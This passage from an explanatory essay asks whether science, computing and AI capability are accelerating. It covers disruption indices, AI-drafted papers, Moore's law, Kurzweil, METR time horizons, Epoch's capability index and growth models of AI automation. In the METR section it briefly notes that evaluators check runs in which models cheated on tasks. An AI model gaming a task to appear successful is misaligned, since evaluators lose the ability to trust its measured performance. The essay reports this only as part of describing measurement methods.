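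*Nature* published their critique on 12 August 2026, together with a reply from the original team. According to VUB, the critics' university, the published version has a more cautious title than the 2024 version and calls the errors a partial cause of the measured decline. In an earlier version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) objected that a fifth of the works in the SciSciNet sample were not research. They found obituaries, editorials and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which legitimately have no references. Of the 100 papers that the critics had checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, the main source for the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references recorded there. When the team reran the analysis with a correction for papers without references, the average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the difference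 between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

The reply shows that the sample of 100 exaggerates the errors in the original data. But most of the decline in the Web of Science average also disappeared when the critics removed the papers with a score of 1, so the size of the decline depends heavily on a small group of papers. Removing them all overcorrects, because some may really have been disruptive. Some decline probably remains, though much less than the 2023 averages suggested.

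Even with perfect data, the index might not measure scientific progress. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) that scores fall as scientists publish more papers with longer lists of references. A longer list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, which increases B and R. Their reanalysis found a possible rise in disruptiveness between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, used data from a study of 2010 papers to rank countries by their share of papers with positive scores. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. Smaller research systems may score higher because their scientists cite differently.

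Some evidence for a decline does not use citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 105 studies, including some based on the wording of patents and the features of cars and phones, and most reported a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote this review, and many of the studies use versions of the disputed index. One study found that the share of papers with positive scores fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same. If that is right, scientists published many more papers each year but produced about as many breakthroughs as before.

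### AI and the number of papers

Since 2022, researchers have been able to use AI to draft papers, which weakens the link between the number of papers and the amount of research. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated in 2025 that people had used AI to write or edit at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

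Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that scientists posted more manuscripts after they apparently began using language models. The increase was about a third on one large preprint server and more than half on two others. Some of these scientists might have become more productive anyway, and software for detecting AI-written text makes mistakes. If every scientist published a third more papers, the yearly total would rise by as much as it does in about six years of 5% growth. The number of papers would grow faster for a while even if scientists had discovered nothing extra.

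The quality of the additional papers is harder to measure. Kusumegi and colleagues found that manuscripts with more complex writing used to be more likely to be published in a journal, but among manuscripts written with AI, they were less likely to be. Editors and readers have therefore lost a quick way of judging papers. The study does not show that AI-assisted research is worse on average. For scientists who are not native English speakers, help with writing may simply remove an unfair obstacle.

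Papers based on open health datasets are a clearer example of low quality. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) describes a surge in such papers over three years, many with misleading or biologically implausible findings. In a 2025 study, Spick and other colleagues counted papers that each used one American health survey to link a single factor to a disease. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in the first ten months of 2024. When they corrected 28 findings about depression for the many links researchers could have tested, only 13 remained statistically significant. AI makes such papers easier to produce, but so do ready-made analysis software and paper mills, companies that sell papers to researchers who need publications. Some journals now reject papers of this kind automatically.

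### How much knowledge a doubling of papers represents

By Price's estimates, papers double every 15 years and important discoveries every 20, so important discoveries increase by 68% while papers double. American total factor productivity has grown more slowly, by a little over 1% a year since the 1950s, or about a sixth in the 14 years that papers take to double. This measure excludes knowledge with no commercial use, such as most of astronomy, and it also rises for reasons other than science. If the yearly number of highly disruptive papers has stayed constant since the 1960s, doubling the yearly number of papers has not increased the yearly number of breakthroughs.

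Knowledge still grows on each of these measures, but more slowly than the number of papers. A doubling of papers is good evidence that the research workforce has grown, at least before AI began to help with the writing, but it is not evidence that knowledge has doubled. The number of papers also doubles no faster now than it did in the mid-nineteenth century, so it gives no reason to expect the next doubling of knowledge to come sooner than the last.

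## Computing power and AI performance

People who expect accelerating growth often point to computing, which has improved much faster than populations or economies have grown. But "computing power" can refer to the number of transistors on a chip, the amount of computation a dollar buys, the speed of the largest machines or the amount of computation used to train an AI model. All four have grown exponentially for long periods, but at different rates, and only training computation has clearly begun to double faster than it used to.

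### Chips, prices, machines and training runs

Moore's law goes back to 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had doubled about every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Transistor counts doubled every 2.0 years on average between Intel's first microprocessor, which had about 2,300 in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which had 208 billion in 2024. Some of that growth came from using more silicon. Blackwell joins two pieces, each with more than 60 times the area of Intel's chip, and transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years. In 2021, Vinding expected Moore's law to end within a few years. Measured by transistors per chip, it still held in 2024, although chip makers had needed far more researchers to keep it going.

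Buyers care more about how much computation their money buys. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared machines with clerks doing arithmetic by hand. He found that computing had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard he used, and that almost all of the improvement came after about 1940. In a 2001 version of the study, he put growth since 1940 at 55% a year, a doubling every 19 months. Growth has been slower since then. AI companies now rely on graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) compared 470 of these chips from 2006 to 2021 and found that computation per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years.

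The Top500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993. The leader in June 2013 was about 570,000 times as fast as the first leader, a doubling every year or so. The leader in November 2024 was only 51 times as fast as the one in 2013, a doubling every two years. Vinding used this slowdown to argue against a growth explosion, but the list leaves out most of the machines that AI companies own. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on 500 such machines and found that the performance of the leading ones had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, doubling every nine months. Owners achieved this by buying more and better chips, and the cost of a leading machine rose 1.9-fold a year.

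Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and every six months afterwards, according to Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022). Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, later estimated that training computation grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, doubling every five or six months. This growth did pause, and Vinding thought it had stopped after 2018. On Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about as much computation for GPT-3 in 2020 as DeepMind had for its Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. But OpenAI then used more than 60 times as much for GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

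| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1 year (to 1965) | 2 years (1971–2024) | longer, then steady |
| Computation per dollar | 1.6 years (1940–2001) | 2.5 years (2006–2021) | longer |
| Fastest machine on the Top500 list | 1 year (1993–2013) | 2 years (2013–2024) | longer |
| Leading AI supercomputers | no comparable series | 9 months (2019–2025) | too short a record to tell |
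| Computation for training AI models | 20 months (before 2010) | 5 to 6 months (2010–2024) | shorter once, then steady |

Training computation grew much faster than computation per dollar because developers spent more money on each model and trained it for longer. This faster growth can continue only as long as developers keep finding more money to spend.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

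The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil went further than Moore. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that every computing technology eventually reaches its limits, but a new one takes over and continues the same curve. He counted five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He also argued that the doubling time shrinks because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next one faster. By his count, computation per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

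Kurzweil believed that technical progress in general was speeding up too, with its pace doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (A smooth doubling every ten years gives about 15,000. To get 20,000, one has to count each decade at the pace it reaches at its end.)

In the essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2023, which was his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2023 performed about 5 × 10¹³ operations a second at ordinary precision and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ at the low precision that suffices for much AI work. His forecast was therefore too high by a factor of 50 to 400, depending on the precision. Under his argument, the doubling time of one year should have kept falling, but it has risen to about two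 and a half years.

Kurzweil's idea that one computing technology takes over from another has held up better. Processor clock speeds stopped rising around 2005, and designers responded by putting more processors side by side. Graphics processors then took over much of the most demanding work. But they are still integrated circuits, the fifth technology in his sequence, and no sixth has replaced them. A succession of technologies can also prolong exponential growth without accelerating it, if each improves at the same rate as the one before. Nordhaus's figures show slow improvement before a sharp break around the Second World War, rather than a gradual speed-up before 1940.

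In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil supported the wider claim with 15 lists of milestones in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer. For each event, he plotted the time until the next one against how long ago it happened, both on logarithmic scales. The points lay close to a straight line, with the gaps between events getting shorter toward the present.

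Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled one of those lists, became a critic of Kurzweil. He objected that choosing milestones is a matter of judgement and that the lists were not independent of one another. In a 2002 study, he found that a logistic curve could describe the milestones as well as an exponential one could. On the logistic curve, the pace of change peaked at about the time he was writing.

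The way milestones are chosen can make history appear to accelerate. Suppose a historian in the year 2000 picks one event from 8,000 years ago, one from 4,000 years ago, one from 2,000 years ago and so on. The gaps between events are 4,000 years, 2,000 years, 1,000 years and so on, and they form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart whatever the events were. A historian with the same habit in 1500 would have found that everything was speeding up towards 1500. People know more about recent history and divide it more finely, so the agreement between 15 lists might reflect a habit that their compilers share. The lists are therefore weak evidence of acceleration, even if acceleration happened.

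### How METR measures a time horizon

AI models now provide a record of performance as well as of computation. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. It pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then averages the times of those who succeed. Each model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a logistic curve then links each model's chance of success to the human time. One can write this curve as

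p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^b

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success becomes less likely on longer tasks. When t equals h, p is 50%. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

A model with an eight-hour horizon may still be unable to do a day of someone's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who knew it well would often be faster. If all the human times were 50% too long, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would be the same. Errors affect the trend if they are proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones.

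In the original paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and gave doubling times for three starting dates.

| Models released since | Doubling time with the old tasks, days | Doubling time with the new tasks, days |
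|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

A horizon that doubles every 197 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Part of the difference in the table comes from the change in tasks. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. The new figure for 2019 changed so little because METR kept the old scores for the oldest models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, got slower rates from the older tasks by taking each year separately. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

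Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months than to three. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put it at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic put it at roughly four months. METR had corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered some recent horizons by up to a fifth. The horizon has been doubling faster since 2024 than it did before, but there is no sign that the doubling time has fallen below the 89 days in the January table.

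Even the faster doubling since 2024 might partly reflect the use of human time as the scale for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

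METR's figures are consistent with this. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 (5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (60 minutes), the time horizon doubled every 80 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (320 minutes), it doubled about every 113 days. These rates are rough because each is based on only two models, but they show how the easier early doublings make a trend line that begins in 2024 steeper.

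### Longer tasks and real work

METR's tasks are now nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Such measurements cannot show whether the trend has sped up, continued or slowed.

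In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. For instance, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI models, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

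OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the AI agents its researchers use at work rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict the famous AI charts. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

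METR's formula helps explain how both impressions can be right. Fitting it to OpenAI's two success rates for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the October rates give about 2.2 hours, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which raises the 50% horizon much more than the 80% horizon. The calculation is crude, especially for the 80% horizon, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

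Either way, the agents' horizon at OpenAI is a small fraction of the 16 hours or more estimated for the best models on METR's tasks. Comparing months is also difficult. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the success rates understate the improvement.

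### Epoch's index and the choice of scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and statistical assumptions determine the spacing of the other scores. The zero point is arbitrary, so the index has no doubling time, and a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130. Growth can only be measured as the number of points the best score gains in a year.

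By that measure, progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI calculated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, at 14 points a year.

The size of the acceleration depends heavily on when the earlier period begins. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the record in April 2024 was 127.6, a gain of 1.3 points a year. Starting with GPT-4 therefore makes progress appear to have become ten times as fast. Epoch AI finds a much smaller acceleration because its data start in December 2021 and include the big improvement before GPT-4, but it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

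Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, to the earlier data on four measures of AI performance, then compared how well each curve predicted the later data. Three measures showed clear acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described these best, one for reasoning models and a lower one for other models. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast.

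The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers had been training them for. The data also covered only a year before the reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. The acceleration might therefore be narrower than the ECI suggests.

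Two straight lines look more like Hanson's growth modes than Roodman's hyperbola. But several accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data aren't enough to tell which is right. METR had earlier found that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbola, but that comparison ended in March 2025.

The same progress can also look steady on one scale and not on another. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 23.8 points and METR's horizon went from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or 5.9 doublings, which is about four ECI points per doubling. A steady gain of 14 points a year therefore corresponds to a horizon that doubles every three and a half months. This progress appears as a straight line on a chart of the ECI and as a steepening curve on a chart of the horizon in hours. The success rate on any fixed set of tasks would rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached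 100%.

The essay *General capability* argues that none of these scales is the natural one. It compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Time horizons have a familiar unit, but Fithian's result means that equal ratios of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty. So whether AI progress is accelerating depends on what we choose to measure progress in.

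OpenAI's measure of initial training, which records how well a model predicts text before developers refine it, gives a curve with yet another shape. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. The ECI rose by more than 25 points during the flat period because developers were improving how models reason, not how well they predict text. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

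### Signs of a further acceleration in 2026

New evidence from Anthropic suggests that the steady trend might be accelerating. METR examined the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes most of this speedup to AI's help with the research.

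METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The result also depends on the unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, believes the acceleration is real, but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The change looks smaller at OpenAI. iXBT reports that the company's internal version of the ECI had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 since late 2024.

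The combined revenue of the leading AI companies has accelerated in the same way as Hanson's sum of exponentials, in which the total speeds up although its parts do not. Todd (2026) notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this revenue looks like steady exponential growth on a logarithmic chart. But it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, so its doubling time fell from about seven months to four. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of it. Once Anthropic makes up most of the revenue, this effect will run out, and the total can speed up further only if one of the companies does.

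### How long spending can keep growing

Rapid growth in computation depends on rapid growth in spending, and spending has a ceiling. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to figures from the Financial Times that Tom's Hardware reported. If their investment kept growing by 77% a year, then nine years later, in 2035, it would be

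$725 billion × 1.77⁹ ≈ $124 trillion

which is more than the whole world now produces in a year, about $120 trillion. If world output grew by 5% a year in money terms in the meantime, the four companies would overtake it in 2036, only a year later. They would run into trouble well before that. Their investment would exceed 5% of today's world output in 2030, and by 2033 it would exceed everything that all the world's companies and governments now invest.

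So the 77% can't last another decade, and probably not even five years. Computing performance would then grow much more slowly. Leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as fast each year while costing 1.9 times as much, so each year a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance (2.5/1.9). If owners spent the same amount on every new machine, performance would grow only 1.3 times a year, doubling every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

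Progress in AI performance might not slow down that much, because developers also learn to get more from the same computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. This pace might not continue if hardware progress slowed, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. The calculation also doesn't apply if AI makes the world economy grow much faster, but then explosive growth has to begin before the money runs short.

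### Why faster computers did not speed up the economy

The other objection is that if exponential progress in computing were enough to accelerate economic growth, it should have done so by now. Even if the computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two and a half years, it grew about a millionfold from 1970 to 2020. World output grew only about fivefold over the same period, and its growth rate fell.

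Rapid growth in computing power has not produced a lasting acceleration in economic growth, partly because computers make up a small part of the economy. An input adds to output growth roughly in proportion to its share of income. If computers account for 2% of all income and the amount of computing grows by 30% a year, they add 0.6 percentage points to growth. That is a valuable contribution, but slower population growth subtracted about twice as much. American productivity did grow faster for about a decade after 1995, and economists attribute much of this to computers, but the improvement faded.

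People who still expect acceleration reply that computers had not yet replaced researchers. A computer could do a scientist's calculations, but the scientist still had to choose the question, design the experiment and work out what the results meant. If calculation takes up 10% of a project, an infinitely fast computer makes the project only 11% faster. If machines can do 90% of the work, the project can go up to ten times as fast, and if they can do all of it, its speed no longer depends on how fast people work. On this view, growth could stay the same after a millionfold improvement in calculation and still speed up greatly after a much smaller improvement in AI.

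The reply is consistent with the last fifty years, but that is partly because it predicts no acceleration until machines can do nearly all of the work. In late 2026, they could not. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

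## Growth theory: why growth might speed up again, and what could stop it

A curve that fitted past growth will keep fitting only as long as whatever caused the growth keeps working. The 1960 formula for world population, for example, failed once families chose to have fewer children. Anyone who expects growth to accelerate again therefore needs to explain what would cause it. Most people who offer an explanation take it from economists' theories of growth, in which more output leads to more ideas, which raise output further.

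### How output and ideas feed each other

A company that builds a copy of its factory, with the same machines and number of workers, should produce twice as much. It doesn't have to invent its product again, because any number of factories can use the same design at once. If its engineers also find a way to get twice as much out of each factory, output rises fourfold. Doubling people, machines and ideas therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

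Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if people can turn extra output into more of every input. Economists call an input accumulable if investing output increases it. Machines are accumulable, and so is technology, because output funds research. Davidson argues that labour was also accumulable until the late nineteenth century, because more food meant more people, as in Kremer's model. After birth rates fell, output still funded machines and research but no longer produced more workers. A factory with a fixed staff gains less from each extra machine, and for the same reason growth in the richest economies stopped accelerating and settled at a steady rate.

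If AI could do people's work, companies could use their output to pay for more AI workers, so the labour supply could again grow with output. This would restore the feedback loop between output and ideas.

### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that links researchers to new technology. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the new technology that researchers add each year. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers produce only 74% more new technology. The exponent β, which is positive, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

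Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·L^λ/A^β. A fixed number of researchers achieves slower and slower growth, because A^β keeps rising. Growth stays constant only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to make up for this, and then

growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of the number of researchers

Based on Bloom and colleagues' figures, λ/β is about 0.32 for the American economy. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3%. This would explain why growth has only held steady while research has increased so much. It is also why Davidson takes stagnation seriously. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and so will technology.

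Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour depends on computing power, C, and on how efficiently the software uses it. If A stands for that efficiency, then L = C·A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. With C fixed, the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1, this is hyperbolic growth, with λ − β in place of B. Improving the software raises the growth rate by providing more AI researchers, but lowers it by using up the easier ideas. The table shows the result for two values of β if λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year.

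| | β = 0.3 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, 1+λ−β | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in the growth rate each time A doubles | rises by 41% | falls by 29% |
| Five successive doublings, in months | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 |

The formula reaches infinity after 41 months if β is 0.3. If β is 1.3, efficiency keeps improving indefinitely, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

Nobody knows the right values of λ and β for AI research. If better AI software were as hard to find as improvements in the American economy as a whole, λ/β would be 0.32. With λ at 0.8, β would then be 2.5, each doubling would take more than three times as long as the one before, and progress would soon become very slow. On the other hand, Ord points out that A measures efficiency, not intelligence. The equation describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same ability, so it leaves out any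 gains from their becoming more intelligent.

### When the economy can build more computers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, drop the assumption of fixed computing power. If machines can do all the work, output depends only on technology and on the stock of machines, K:

output = A·K^c

Growth then accelerates if

λ/β + c > 1

To see why, suppose the economy puts 1% more into both machines and research. The machines add c% to output, and the research eventually adds another λ/β%. If the total is more than 1%, output grows by more than the inputs did, and investing the extra output repeats the gain on a larger scale. With λ/β at 0.32, c only has to exceed 0.68. If doubling all the machines, including the AI workers, doubled output, as in the copied factory, c would be 1. At present machines need people to work with them, so c is closer to 0.3. The two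 gains then total about 0.6%, which fits the fact that growth hasn't accelerated over the past century.

Acceleration might not need new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations a year. When they wrote, a dollar's worth of AI hardware could perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ a year, so the hardware for one AI worker would cost around $15,000. If that AI could replace an average American worker, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year.

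This result is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. If the software needed ten times as much computation as a brain, each AI worker would cost $150,000, and by their formula the economy would have to invest its entire output to grow that fast. But if computation per dollar kept improving at its recent rate, a tenfold difference in cost would disappear in a little over eight years. The result depends more on whether the AI can do essentially everything an average worker does.

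Erdil and Besiroglu think the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about even. Of the nine objections they consider, they take regulation especially seriously, but think governments would have to coordinate worldwide for a long time to hold growth back. They also see possible bottlenecks in land, energy and other inputs that are slow to increase, though they complain that critics rarely calculate how much growth such limits would still allow. They find it less convincing that people would refuse to buy what AI produces.

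### Whether the past makes 30% growth plausible

Davidson also makes an argument, which he calls the ignorance story, that doesn't depend on any model of growth. Growth has risen a great deal in the past, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another rise. From the data alone, he would neither expect explosive growth by 2100 nor dismiss it. After also considering the models, he still finds both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

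The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's work, considers 30% growth very unlikely. He objects to the idea that a tenfold rise from 0.3% to 3% makes another tenfold rise more credible. If early growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. It is more reliable to say that growth rose by about three percentage points, and no economy at the technological frontier has added anything close to thirty.

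Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive to uncertain ancient figures. But he imagined two economists in 1600. One argues that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, and might do so again. The other replies that growth has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth is absurd because the economy would double in 25 years. The second economist would have been wrong. The example shows that unprecedented growth isn't impossible, but it benefits from hindsight. The same tenfold argument in 1920 would have suggested that growth might reach 30%, which it still hasn't.

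Benjamin Jones also doubts that people could rebuild the economy quickly enough. Incomes that grow by 30% a year increase about 700-fold in 25 years, which would mean replacing most equipment and buildings with something far more productive. The owners of existing airports and aircraft would lose their investments and pilots would lose their jobs, so many of them would try to stop the replacement. Davidson thinks AI could provide better medical advice, teaching or entertainment without much new infrastructure. He also argues that if one region allowed automation and grew explosively, others would either copy it or become a small part of the world economy. Jones found a short period of 30% growth, perhaps a decade, easier to believe than a long one.

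### When new ideas become harder to find

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) disputes the research part of the loop. It cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity is falling and concludes that each doubling of the number of AI researchers would bring a smaller gain than the last. It also objects that such models are too sensitive to small changes in c. In the simplest version, growth fades if c is slightly below 1 and accelerates toward infinity if c is slightly above it.

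Erdil and Besiroglu's model largely avoids both problems. It produces acceleration for any c above 0.68, and its figure of 0.32 for the return on research already allows for falling research productivity. But the 0.68 threshold holds only if the return stays at 0.32, and the Foundation for American Innovation expects the return to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If c were 0.8, acceleration would stop once the return fell below 0.2. The historical estimate can't show whether the return will fall, because it comes from an economy that grew by a few per cent a year with human researchers.

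The same article argues that faster growth in one industry may not spread to the rest. A pizzeria might use its profits to find ever cheaper ways to make pizza, but customers eventually want something else, and ideas for making pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. Human demand could also run short, since even a billionaire has only 24 hours a day to enjoy what he buys. Anton Korinek, another of Davidson's reviewers, raises the possibility that output could include what AI systems and robots use themselves, which would make human demand less of a limit. The article still predicts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time and not to a sustained 30%.

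*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises a stronger claim, that AI will improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He argues that the easy discoveries are made first, so later ones get harder, and that this would still be true if AI did the research. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to interrupt self-improvement.

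Thorstad's comparison shows why β is positive, but not whether it is larger than λ. If every catch paid for many more boats, the total catch could keep growing faster even as the fish became harder to find. His case is strongest against people who take a brief period of rapid progress as evidence that rapid progress will continue. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in the ability to design machines can have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person did not. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas.

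Thorstad's last reason is weaker. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. It is unclear which scale better measures intelligence. Thorstad treats economic claims about AI as separate and worth serious consideration. The world economy could grow by 30% a year without AI becoming thousands of times more intelligent than people.

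### Tasks that hold back the rest

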